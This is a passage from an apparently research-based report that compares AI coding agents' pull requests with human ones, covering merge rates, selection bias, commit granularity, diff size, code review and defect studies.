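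Task labels can also be wrong. Researchers usually have a language model assign them, because hundreds of thousands of pull requests are too many to label by hand. The model that Barrak and colleagues used chose the right type for about 88% of changes. But in a hand check of 20 unmerged agent pull requests that it had labeled as documentation, only 7 had the right label. Many of the others were new features that came with documentation.

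Matching on size raises a different problem. The median silent agent pull request in this study changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for people. Adjusting for size makes the comparison fairer if agents get larger tasks. But it hides a real weakness if agents write more code than a person would for the same task and reviewers reject some changes for their length. A pull request doesn't show which explanation is right, so it's best to report the gap with and without the adjustment. In the study by Barrak and colleagues, adding size, tool and month together moved the silent agents' lead by 2.3 points, far less than adding the repository did.

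### Which pull requests to count

People open some pull requests without meaning to merge them, for example to run the automated tests or show colleagues an idea. Barrak and colleagues looked for these among pull requests closed without a merge. They used a language model to label why each one was closed, then corrected its totals using a sample they had checked by hand. They estimated that 28.7% of the unmerged human pull requests were never meant to be merged, compared with 3.4% for silent agents and 0.6% for disclosed ones. Before the correction, the human figure was 5.3%.

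If that is right, the human merge rate understates how often people succeed when they try, and agents are further behind than the raw figures suggest. But the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the human figure of 14.5% to 42.9%. In a separate hand review of 60 unmerged agent pull requests, all of types where agents did relatively badly, only 44 had clearly been meant for merging, so there could be many more agent experiments than the 3.4% and 0.6% suggest. Cynthia and colleagues describe one in which a developer asked Copilot for an experimental redesign, stopped it after seeing the first output, and closed the pull request, which a merge rate counts as a failure.

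The 60 cases also show that a pull request's closure is weak evidence about the quality of its code. Barrak and colleagues could find no reason for 27 of the closures. Twelve pull requests were closed because another replaced them, and six were closed after objections to the approach or failed checks. Someone explicitly objected to the work being an agent's in only four cases.

One way to exclude experiments is to count only pull requests that drew a response from someone else. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* requires at least one review or comment from a person or account other than the creator. Among these pull requests, 64.7% of Devin's test changes were merged, compared with 59.6% of Codex's, even though Devin's overall rate was lower (61.6% against 77.9%). Rahman and colleagues, who applied no such filter to the same release, found the opposite for tests, with 84% merged for Codex and 50%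 for Devin. The filter, together with limits on licenses and open pull requests, kept 47% of Devin's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's. Most of Codex's were merged or closed without any discussion, so the few that remained were probably those that reviewers found difficult.

Studies of code quality often count only merged pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* by Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from Python projects with 2,275 merged human ones, and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. This result helps a maintainer decide how far to trust agent code that has passed review. It is weaker evidence about the code agents submit, because reviewers have already rejected the changes they thought were bad. If reviewers rejected more of the agents' changes, the merged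 pull requests could look equally good even though the agents' submissions were worse.

### Matching pull requests in pairs

Pairing each agent pull request with a similar human one controls for several differences at once. Barrak and colleagues did this for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers and other resources from configuration files. They matched each agent pull request with the human one closest in time in the same repository, within 90 days, preferring one of similar size and using each human pull request only once. This gave 6,688 pairs with a median gap of seven days. In 74% of the pairs, both pull requests were in the same size class.

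The researchers then looked for six configuration problems that can waste resources or make a system harder to manage, such as oversized servers or logs kept forever. The main analysis covers the 2,645 pairs in which both the agent's change and the human's change were to Amazon's cloud services, because the problem definitions were written for those services. Among these pairs, 10.4% of the agent changes and 10.3% of the human changes introduced at least one problem.

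The pairs break down like this:

| | Human change introduced a problem | Human change did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent change introduced a problem | 95 | 179 |
| Agent change did not | 176 | 2,195 |

The paired odds ratio depends only on the pairs in which one change introduced a problem and the other did not. Only the agent introduced a problem in 179 pairs, and only the person did in 176, so the ratio is 179 / 176, or 1.02. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.83 to 1.25, which rules out a large difference in either direction. For disclosed agents alone, with 351 pairs, the interval is 0.77 to 1.96, so they could still be considerably worse than people.

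Both changes introduced a problem in 95 pairs, compared with about 28 expected if problems had been spread at random. Some projects are evidently prone to problems whoever writes the code, which is why pairing within a repository was worthwhile. The most common problem was keeping Terraform's record of what it has set up outside shared storage, which is often a decision for the whole project. The task mattered too. Among changes that created new infrastructure, about 39% of the agents' and about 40% of people's introduced a problem.

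Agents' lower merge rates within repositories therefore don't seem to come from the six kinds of problem the detector checked for. They could still come from other errors in the configurations, or from how reviewers treat agents.

### Older or current human work

Human code from before 2021 is almost certainly free of language-model help, but using it as a baseline can mislead because people's habits have since changed. Horikawa and colleagues compared human commits in the same projects across three periods. The median commit changed 16 lines in both 2020–21 and 2023–24, and 21 lines in 2025–26, when Copilot's median was 26. A typical Copilot commit is therefore 63% larger than a human one from 2020–21, but only 24% larger than a current human one. Much of the gap measured against the older baseline comes from the change in human commits over time.

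The size of this problem depends on the measure. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents' code deteriorates over repeated changes, also compares human code from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The median verbosity score, which measures redundant code, rose only from 0.155 to 0.166, and the typical rise within individual projects was 0.002. Agents averaged 0.44, so for this measure an older human baseline would give much the same result as a current one.

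Current human pull requests have the opposite weakness, because they include agent work that left no trace. This may explain some of the rise from 16 to 21 lines. When human habits have become more like the agents', an older baseline makes the gap look too wide and a current one may make it look too narrow. Using both gives a rough range for the true difference. If only one can be used, human pull requests from the same months as the agents' are usually better, since the same maintainers reviewed them under the same rules.

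The two groups must also have had the same amount of time to reach an outcome. Russo's data on agent pull requests stopped in July 2025, but he collected the human ones in June 2026, so slow ones had almost a year longer to finish. He therefore treated any human pull request that closed after the July date as still open, which affected 8.1% of those that had closed. The variance between repositories in how quickly they dealt with pull requests was 1.39 times as large for agents as for people before this correction, and 1.76 times as large after it.

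*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cautions that comparing only pull requests from the same month, which removes the effect of the month, may also remove part of a real difference between agents and people.

### What matching cannot remove

People consider things that no label records when they choose which tasks to give an agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers give agents simple, repetitive work and tend to keep complex logic and security-critical code for themselves. Two fixes to the same project can both be 20 lines long even though one corrects an obvious mistake and the other a fault that took days to find. If the agent mostly gets the obvious ones, even a closely matched comparison makes it look more reliable than it is.

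Users' choice of which tasks to give agents can also bias the comparison against agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 agent users when they prefer to work without an agent. The most common answer, given by 59%, was when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, which would keep some of the easiest work in the human group. About half preferred to work alone when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, and 38% when correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. It is therefore hard to tell whether the selection of tasks makes agents look better or worse.

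People also choose which results to submit. Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged 86.6% of the pull requests with Copilot's work that developers opened, but 70.3% of those the agent opened. For Devin, the rates were 65.9% and 42.8%, though the first covers only 88 pull requests. Discarding failures could by itself produce a gap like Copilot's. If 70 of an agent's 100 attempts are good enough to merge and it submits them all, its merge rate is 70%. If a developer first discards 20 of the 30 bad ones, the rate becomes 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, with no change in the agent.

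Selection is probably not the whole explanation for Copilot. These are raw rates, and developers may open more of their agent-written pull requests in projects that readily merge pull requests anyway. For Claude Code, the two rates were almost the same, at 88.3% and 89.8%.

If developers had discarded just one agent attempt without submitting it for every ten they submitted, only about 79% of all agent attempts would have been merged, which is close to the human rate. People also abandon their own drafts, and GitHub has no record of either kind unless someone uploads them. Maintainers who run an agent themselves can make a better comparison by listing every task they give it, including the failures, and randomly assigning similar issues to the agent or a person.

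## What the number and size of commits show

Whoever does the work decides where one commit ends and the next begins. Programmers often advise one another to keep commits small and give each a single purpose. They call such a commit *atomic*, and one that mixes separate tasks *tangled*. Research on people gives only modest support to the idea that many small commits are a sign of careful work. The idea is weaker still for agents, because their tools often determine when they commit.

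### Why programmers want small commits

Suppose a pull request renames a function in 30 files and also changes how one of those files calculates a price. If everything is in one commit, the reviewer has to find the new calculation among dozens of harmless edits. Separate commits let the reviewer skim the rename and study the calculation.

Small commits are also easier to undo. Git, the program that records a project's history, can revert a commit with one command, but that command undoes everything in the commit. If the price calculation shares a commit with the rename and turns out to be wrong, someone has to separate them by hand.

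The third benefit of small commits is that they make it easier to trace a bug that appears later. A developer can find the commit that introduced the bug by testing older versions of the project, halving the range of possible commits each time, so about ten tests are enough to search 1,000 commits. The developer must then find the bug within that commit, and a smaller commit leaves less code to inspect.

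Small commits make it easier to undo changes and trace bugs because of how Git works. Finding out whether they also help reviewers or contain fewer faults requires measurement.

### What researchers measured and what they only recommend

Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013). They used only commits whose messages referred to a resolved issue, and labeled a commit tangled or atomic only when they had no doubt. Of 3,047 bug fixes, they labeled 298 tangled and 251 atomic, and couldn't decide about the other 2,498. At least about 10% of the fixes were therefore tangled, and this minimum ranged from 7% to 20% between projects. The true share could be much higher. More than half of the fixes they could classify were tangled, but that probably overstates the share, because tangled commits are easy to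 recognize when their messages mention extra work.

Herzig and Zeller measured how tangled commits harm research. If a commit fixes a bug in one file and tidies three others, a program that counts bugs by file will count a bug in all four. When they separated the tangled commits with an algorithm, the bug counts changed for an average of 16.6% of files. A later study of five Java projects, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, found that such errors made little difference to models that only predict whether a file has any bugs. Herzig and Zeller didn't measure harm to developers, and they wrote that tangled changes "should not be forbidden", since renaming a misleading function can be a sensible part of fixing the bug it caused.

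In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), four people labeled each of the 289,904 lines changed in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, and a label counted if at least three agreed. Only 25.1% of the lines fixed the bug, while 39.6% changed tests and 14.0% changed documentation. In production code, which excludes tests and examples, 49.2% of the lines fixed the bug. Just 4.3% were unrelated improvements or refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does.

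Most of this mixing is harmless. Herbold and colleagues describe adding tests along with a fix as good practice, so a commit can change code, tests and documentation and still have one purpose. But it's often hard to tell which changes serve that purpose. The labelers in their study failed to agree on 14.3% of the lines of production code, mostly because they couldn't settle whether a line was part of the fix.

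Small changes had fewer faults in a study of telephone switch software. Purushothaman and Perry examined a part of the software with nearly two million lines of code in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, which preceded their article *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (2005). Fewer than 4% of one-line changes led to an error, compared with nearly half of changes affecting more than 500 lines. The researchers counted a change as leading to an error if a later bug fix edited the same lines. This makes part of the increase automatic, because a larger change has more lines that a later fix might edit.

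These figures don't show that dividing work into smaller commits makes it safer. At an error rate of 4%, 500 separate one-line changes would produce about 20 errors, whereas half of the changes above 500 lines had no recorded error. Purushothaman and Perry also combined all edits made to a file for the same request, even if the developer had saved them in several steps. They therefore measured how much code a task changed rather than how many commits it took.

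di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested the benefit to reviewers in an experiment. They asked 12 professional developers and 16 students to review about 100 changed lines in a small computer game. The change combined new behavior for one of the enemies with a refactoring, and the researchers had planted three defects in it. Half of the participants saw one pull request with a single commit, and the other half saw two pull requests, one for each task.

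| Result for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and di Biase and colleagues didn't adjust for running several tests. Their reviewers didn't find more defects when the change was split, though they still recommend splitting changes as a best practice. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also compared separate pull requests, so it is only indirect evidence about separate commits within one pull request.

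### How the working history disappears

Even a person's commits are an unreliable record of how they worked, because Git lets people rewrite them:

- *Amending* replaces the latest commit with a corrected version.
- *Rebasing* copies commits onto a newer version of the project, and the developer can combine, reorder or drop some of them along the way.
- *Squash merging* leaves a single commit for the whole pull request in the project's main history.

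Git history can be rewritten, so a neat series of three commits may have started as twenty messy ones, and a single large commit may combine many careful steps. Bird and colleagues warned researchers about this in 2009, and Kalliamvakou and colleagues raised a similar problem with GitHub's data in 2014.

A squash merge obscures the commit history least, since GitHub still lists the original commits on the pull request's page. But that list can't show what the author amended or combined before submitting the work.

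Squash merging also changes the apparent size of commits. If a pull request has six commits of 50 lines each, squash merging records them as one commit of 300 lines. If only one of the six credits an agent, and the combined commit keeps that credit, all 300 lines will count as the agent's. Horikawa and colleagues didn't filter out squash merges when they collected commits from projects' main histories, and they warn that such merges can mix human and agent work.

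### How many commits agents make

Ogenrwot and Businge report contradictory results on whether agents or humans make more commits per pull request. They compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones from AIDev's second release. The number of commits differed more than any other feature they measured, with humans making more (the Cliff's delta of 0.54 mentioned earlier). But their totals of 440,295 agent commits and 23,242 human ones work out to 18.3 commits per agent pull request and 4.6 per human one.

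Both figures could be correct if a few agent pull requests had thousands of commits, which would raise the average but barely affect Cliff's delta. The agent total may also be a count of something other than commits, such as one entry for each changed file. The agent and human commits came from different sources, and Ogenrwot and Businge don't explain the mismatch.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, used the same release and found a median of one commit per agent pull request and two per human one. The typical agent pull request in this data therefore does seem to have fewer commits, but the 0.54 should be treated with caution until someone resolves the conflict.

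Codex dominates this release, so the agents' median largely reflects its habits, and the difference may have little to do with how agents in general divide their work. The mix of tasks probably explains a small part of the difference. Pham and Ghaleb estimate that, compared with new features, documentation changes have 26% fewer commits, test changes have 28% fewer, and routine chores have 13% more. Documentation and tests made up 19% of agents' pull requests, and chores made up 13% of people's. These shares would lower the agents' average by only about 7% relative to the human one.

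Pham and Ghaleb also found that each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of a merge. But a difficult change may both need more corrections and be more likely to fail, so making fewer commits wouldn't necessarily get more work merged. Their model also didn't account for which agent did the work. If Codex, which has a high merge rate, tends to make few commits, that alone could produce the pattern. Sohail and colleagues, by contrast, found that Copilot's pull requests were merged more often when developers asked the agent for more work, which usually means more commits.

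Barrak and colleagues found no such difference in pull requests that changed infrastructure code, where people, silent agents and disclosed agents all typically used two commits. The agents put more lines into each pull request, so they also put more into each commit.

| Study | Pull requests | Agent commits | Human commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Merged, from AIDev | 18.3 (average) | 4.6 (average) |
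| Pham and Ghaleb | Closed, from AIDev | 1 (median) | 2 (median) |
| Barrak and colleagues | Infrastructure code | 2 (typical) | 2 (typical) |

### How large agents' commits are

People often make very small commits. In *The dominance of small code contributions*, Riehle found that the most common size in a sample of more than eight million open-source commits was a single line, at more than 12% of the total. The median is higher because some commits are very large. In Horikawa and colleagues' recent data, Claude Code's median was 60 lines, compared with 21 for people and 26 for Copilot.

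Claude Code's median is almost three times the human one, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Horikawa and colleagues also compared agent and human commits within each repository. For added lines, the typical Cliff's delta was 0.22 for Claude Code and 0.11 for Copilot. If we split ties evenly, a random Claude Code commit adds more lines than a random human commit from the same repository about 61% of the time. For Copilot it is about 55%, where 50% would mean no difference.

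*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 128,018 projects, also found that commits made with agents were larger than those made by people alone. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly well established, but its cause isn't. Agents may get larger tasks, or projects may squash-merge agents' work more often. Speed could matter too, since a person might commit half-finished work before going home, while an agent that completes the same change in ten minutes may not need to save it partway.

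### Patterns that come from the tool

Robbes and colleagues explain that most agents either commit automatically or have a tool for doing so. An agent's commit pattern can therefore depend on the product's design, its settings and the project's instructions.

Copilot's agent starts its pull requests with an automatic commit titled "Initial plan", which adds one to the commit count without dividing the work. A Copilot pull request with two commits may therefore have all its code in one of them, while a person with two commits may have split the work into two steps. This may partly explain why agents and people had the same typical number of commits in the infrastructure data, where Copilot opened nearly half of the disclosed agent pull requests.

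The template can also create false trends. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's commit messages contained the "Initial plan" line. By April, during the temporary dip in template use that Horikawa and colleagues noticed, only 8.8% did. The lists of original commits that squash merges leave in messages also became rarer and then recovered. This suggests that the workflow changed temporarily, so the drop in "Initial plan" lines isn't evidence that Copilot planned less carefully in April.

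Some tools commit once at the end of each session, so their pull requests contain one commit for the original task and one for each later request. Five commits from such a tool might mean that a reviewer had to ask for four corrections, while five from a person could reflect a well-organized change.

Message length is a weak sign of care for the same reason. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for people. Writing 73 words about a commit takes a person effort, but Claude Code does it routinely. The messages can still be useful. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did; the median similarity scores were 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people.

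### The same change recorded three ways

Imagine that a web application needs a way to export its data as a spreadsheet, and that the finished change comes to 300 lines. A developer or agent could submit it as six commits, each with a clear purpose:

1. Move the date-formatting code to a shared file (40 lines).
2. Fix a time-zone error in that code and add a test (20 lines).
3. Add the exporter and its tests (120 lines).
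4. Add a web address for downloading the file, with tests (70 lines).
5. Add a download button (30 lines).
6. Update the documentation (20 lines).

The same 300 lines could also be submitted as a single commit, or as six checkpoints that a tool saved automatically, one every 50 lines. Suppose the checkpoints often stop in the middle of a function, so the project builds only after the third and sixth. The finished code is identical in all three cases.

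| | One commit | Six meaningful commits | Six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of commits | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Median lines per commit | 300 | 35 | 50 |
| Commits at which the project builds | 1 of 1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Undoing only the time-zone fix | By hand | One command | By hand |
| Lines left to inspect after tracing a bug in the exporter | 300 | 120 | 150 |

The last row assumes that one of the first three checkpoints introduced the bug. The developer can't test the first two because they don't build, so the search can only narrow the bug down to all 150 lines.

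A reviewer can infer very little from a pull request with a single commit. A person may not have thought about dividing the work, or may have divided it carefully and then combined the commits before submitting. If an agent wrote the pull request, it probably commits once per task.

The six meaningful commits show that the author sorted the change by purpose. Sorting takes a person some time, so it suggests that they reviewed the work and understood how its parts fit together. An agent can do it quickly if the project's instructions require it, so it is weaker evidence that an agent's code is right. The reviewer gets the same practical benefits in both cases.

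A study that counted commits would rate the six checkpoints the same as the six meaningful commits, and their median sizes are also close. But the checkpoints show only when the tool saved its work. Reading them one at a time could be harder than reading the whole change at once, since later checkpoints may rewrite code from earlier ones.

### Checks that still work for agents

It's better to check directly for the properties that make small commits useful. These checks work in the same way for agents and people:

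- **Does each commit have one purpose?** Read the commit alongside its message, and treat tests and documentation for the change as part of that purpose. Because Herbold and colleagues' labelers often disagreed, two people should judge each commit separately, without knowing whether an agent made it.
- **Does the project build and pass its tests at every commit?** Git can run the tests automatically after each commit in a series. Leave out commits that change no code, such as an empty plan, because they add nothing that could fail.
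- **Can someone undo a self-contained commit?** Revert a commit such as the time-zone fix, and see whether the rest of the project still builds and passes its tests. This isn't a fair test of a commit that later ones depend on, such as the exporter.

In the example, the six meaningful commits pass all three checks. The single commit passes the second but fails the first, because it combines a bug fix with a new feature. The checkpoints fail the first two. A maintainer could run the same checks on agent and human pull requests from one project and compare the share of each that passes. Ogenrwot and Businge, Pham and Ghaleb, and Barrak and colleagues counted commits without running checks like these, so their results can't show whether agents divide their work well.

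The checks matter most in projects that keep each commit in their main history. If a project squash-merges every pull request, the separate commits help only during review and then disappear from that history. Maintainers of such a project should ask whether the whole pull request has one purpose, since they will later have to revert it or search through it as a single commit.

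## What the size of a change shows

The diff size of a pull request is the number of lines it adds plus the number it deletes, and it is easy to count whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Many projects ask contributors to keep it small, and their reasons amount to four claims: maintainers accept small changes more often, merge them sooner and review them better, and small changes contain fewer defects. Some of these claims have much better support than others. Nearly all the evidence comes from pull requests written by people, who have to work for each extra line, while an agent can add hundreds with almost no effort.

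### Recommended and actual sizes

Most guidance on the size of a change is vague, but a few projects give numbers. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) quotes Google's advice that 100 lines is reasonable and 1,000 is too many, and a Linux rule that limits fixes for stable releases to 100 lines.

Human pull requests are usually far smaller than that. In 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, Kudrjavets and colleagues found a median of 22 changed lines. Three-quarters changed 101 lines or fewer, so a limit of 100 would affect only about the largest quarter. The average was 584 lines, because the largest 1.2% of pull requests contained 76% of all the changed lines. So medians are much better than averages for comparing agents with people.

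Typical sizes also differ between projects. Kudrjavets and colleagues list these medians from earlier studies:

| Project or company | Median lines changed |
|---|---|
| Google | 24 |
| Apache | 25 |
| Linux | 32 |
| Android and AMD | 44 |
| Chrome | 78 |
| Lucent | 263 |

A change of 100 lines would be large for Apache and small for Lucent, so it makes more sense to compare an agent's pull requests with human ones from the same project than with a general size limit.

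### How large agents' changes are

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the pull requests of five agents in AIDev with human ones from popular repositories, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Barrak and colleagues counted the lines in changes to infrastructure code up to May 2026.

| Sample | Author | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Popular repositories | Human | 52 |
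| | Devin | 61 |
| | Codex | 63 |
| | Copilot | 76 |
| | Cursor | 96 |
| | Claude Code | 495 |
| Infrastructure code | Human | 71 |
| | Disclosed agent | 247 |
| | Silent agent | 302 |

Most agents in Kraishan's sample were fairly close to the human level. Claude Code's median was more than nine times the human level, but it comes from only 459 pull requests.

In the infrastructure data, the median pull request from both silent and disclosed agents was three to four times as large as the human median. The sizes still overlapped a great deal. Cliff's delta was 0.31 for silent agents and 0.28 for disclosed ones, so a random agent pull request is larger than a random human one about 65% of the time. Differences in the kind of task probably don't explain the whole gap. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure more often than people did, but silent agents made the largest changes with much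 the same mix of tasks as people.

Other samples show no such gap. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' pull requests in AIDev were generally smaller than people's, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents changed fewer files, though the difference was negligible. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* compares pull requests from the same 1,845 repositories, with data up to September 2026. The geometric mean size was about 194 lines for both agents and people. This sample includes only pull requests that drew a comment on a particular line, so it leaves out any that maintainers merged without discussion.

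Heavy use of AI tools doesn't always make a project's pull requests larger either. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) follows vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. The number of merged pull requests grew about 21-fold in vLLM and 18-fold in SGLang, while the median number of lines added per pull request went from 18 to 19 in vLLM and from 26 to 22 in SGLang.

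### Acceptance

Small patches were accepted more often than average in one of the earliest studies of patch size and acceptance. As Kudrjavets and colleagues recount, Weißgerber and colleagues (2008) found this for patches of up to 15 lines in the FLAC project and up to 24 lines in OpenAFS. Small patches may also have dealt with simpler problems, so the finding doesn't show that shortening a patch would have improved its chances.

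Size mattered little in a much larger study that controlled for other factors. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) modeled the outcomes of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects. Whether the same person submitted and closed the pull request accounted for 31% of the variation that the model explained. The number of changed lines of source code wasn't among the 20 strongest factors, which puts its share below 0.25%. Pull requests that touched many files had slightly lower odds of acceptance, and those with many changed lines of tests had slightly higher odds.

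That result probably understates the effect of size, because the model also controlled for the number of commits, the presence of comments and the time the pull request stayed open. If a long change discourages reviewers, some of the effect would appear as a longer wait or more discussion, and the estimate for size would leave that part out.

The main evidence on agents comes from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, with a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for lines changed and 0.10 for files changed. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time. Failed automated checks separated the two groups better, with a delta of 0.24. A longer change has more places to go wrong, so larger pull requests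 may be rejected partly because they fail more checks.

Ehsani and colleagues also write that each additional line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, which would mean that an extra 100 lines cut the odds by almost two-thirds. But the coefficient in their own model is −0.0000028 per line, or about 0.3% lower odds per 1,000 lines. That figure isn't a good guide either, because the model assumes that every extra line has the same effect, and a few enormous pull requests can pull such an estimate toward zero, a problem that Cliff's delta avoids.

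The mix of agents could explain part of the difference, since projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and only 59% of Claude Code's, which were much longer. But it doesn't explain all of it, because according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent they studied.

Maintainers rarely give size as their reason for a rejection. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of Eclipse and Mozilla in which only 0.3% of rejections were due to a patch being too large. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged agent pull requests, 562 of which were still available, and gave each a main reason:

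| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed tests or builds | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Other | 35 |

Size is not a separate category, though one maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." Some of the 228 pull requests that got no response may also have been so long that nobody wanted to start reviewing them.

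### Speed

Kudrjavets and colleagues tested the claim about speed with Spearman's rank correlation. They ranked pull requests by size and by time to merge, then measured how well the two orders agreed. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. From an initial collection of 845,316 pull requests, they got a correlation of 0.26. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across ten programming languages. In 401,790 reviews from Gerrit and Phabricator, two other code-review systems, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 across eight projects.

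Larger changes tended to take longer to merge in every language and project, so the paper's conclusion that size and time to merge are unrelated is too strong. But the tendency was weak. The rank correlation was 0.26, which means size accounted for only about 7% of the variation in rank (0.26²). Contributors who split a pull request in half therefore have little reason to expect a much faster merge.

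One likely reason is that a pull request spends most of its time waiting. Reviewers in di Biase and colleagues' experiment spent about 14 minutes on roughly 100 lines. At that pace, the median pull request of 22 lines would take three minutes to read, yet the median time to merge was about 17 hours. Kudrjavets and colleagues also cite a study of the Linux kernel in which patch size was linked to time spent in review but not to time until integration.

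For agent pull requests, the time to merge may be even weaker evidence of whether anyone read the code. In Russo's data, projects merged 57.7% of the successful agent pull requests within six minutes of opening. At the pace of that experiment, six minutes is enough to read about 42 lines. Some developers had probably read the code before the pull request was opened, as they can with tools that run on their own computers. Others may have skimmed it or not read it at all. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for merged pull requests with at least one review or comment.

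Size might still affect how soon someone reviews a pull request. Claude Code's pull requests in Kraishan's sample waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first review by a person, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan suggests that the length of Claude Code's pull requests explains the wait, but the projects and tasks also differed.

### Quality of review

Reviewers say small changes are easier to review. In a set of ten interviews that Kudrjavets and colleagues cite, one developer put the limit for a reviewable change at 250 lines. There is less evidence about whether small changes get better reviews. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study at Microsoft by Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), which found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. But in a study by di Biase and colleagues, reviewers didn't find more defects when a change was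 split.

Larger changes should be more of a burden to review, whether a person or an agent wrote them, because the reviewer has more lines to read. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) concludes that larger agent changes increase this burden, though it has no human group for comparison. Larger changes also take more work to merge. *AgenticFlict* (2026) finds that merge conflicts, which arise when a pull request and other recent work change the same lines, become much more common as agent pull requests grow.

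Diff size doesn't capture all the work of reviewing a change, because reviewers also need to know code that the change doesn't touch. In one case from *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, an agent edited a file in the project cybersemics/em, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in another file. Among 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, so reviewers can need different amounts of knowledge for two diffs of the same length.

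Comments on human pull requests showed a similar rise in the same repositories. Only 4.3% of these comments named outside code, but the search method found 39% of such references on human pull requests, compared with 59% on agent ones. Correcting for missed and false matches gives about 9% for both groups. This figure is rough because the estimates of missed references are based on only 21 cases.

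### Defects

A larger change is more likely to contain a defect, if only because it has more lines that could be wrong. Purushothaman and Perry's results from telephone software fit this pattern. It is harder to show that larger changes are also riskier per line.

In a study of Windows Server 2003, Nagappan and Ball (2005) divided the number of lines added or changed in a component by the component's total length, a measure called *relative churn*. Changing 200 lines gives a relative churn of 50% in a component of 400 lines and 1% in one of 20,000. Relative churn predicted well how many defects a component would have for its size, but the raw number of changed lines did not.

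Kamei and colleagues (2013) predicted which changes would introduce defects, so that developers could check the riskiest ones while they still remembered the work. Their models combined the size of a change with the number of files it touched, its purpose, the history of those files and the developer's experience. Using the models, developers could find 35% of the changes that introduced defects with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change.

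Models of this kind are hard to apply to agents. An agent has no single level of experience, since it may be new to a project while the person directing it has worked there for years. The models were also fitted to the size of human changes, and a long human change often indicates a hard task. Researchers would need to retrain and retest them on agents' changes.

Kraishan searched the code added in agents' and people's pull requests for security smells, which are patterns that warn of a possible defect, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one smell appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, 4.6% of people's and 2.5% of Codex's. Per added line, however, Claude Code had only slightly more smells than people did (Cliff's delta 0.05), so much of its high rate per pull request seems to come from the length of its changes. When Kraishan compared all the agents with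 people in five size groups, the only difference was among the largest changes, where agents had slightly fewer smells per line.

It is useful to count problems both per pull request and per line. A maintainer who merges a pull request takes on all the problems in it, so the rate per pull request shows the risk of a merge. The rate per line adjusts for length, but an agent can lower it just by adding harmless lines. Such padding also lowers the amount of follow-up work per changed line.

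### What the lines consist of

Three pull requests can each have 300 changed lines and require very different amounts of attention:

- An update to a software library changes 10 lines by hand, and a tool regenerates 290 lines in a lock file, which records the exact version of each library.
- A new feature has 120 lines of code and 180 lines of tests.
- A cleanup adds 20 lines and deletes 280 that nothing uses any more.

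Generated lines can far outnumber the rest. Kraishan excluded diffs with more than 5,000 added lines from the code analysis, assuming that a tool had produced them. That assumption isn't always right. Of 100 unusually large pull requests that Kudrjavets and colleagues inspected, 31 contained new code, 25 were major restructurings, and only eight updated libraries. It's safer to identify generated files by name and count them separately.

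Neither generated files nor tests seem to explain why agents' infrastructure changes were larger than people's. Terraform was the most common tool in Barrak and colleagues' data, and its generated lock file appeared in 6.9% of silent agents' pull requests, 4.7% of disclosed agents' and 6.6% of people's. Agents were less likely than people to change tests and examples, and more likely to edit the standard files that make up a Terraform module, such as those listing its inputs and outputs. These figures count pull requests rather than lines, so a few very long generated files could still contribute to the difference in size.

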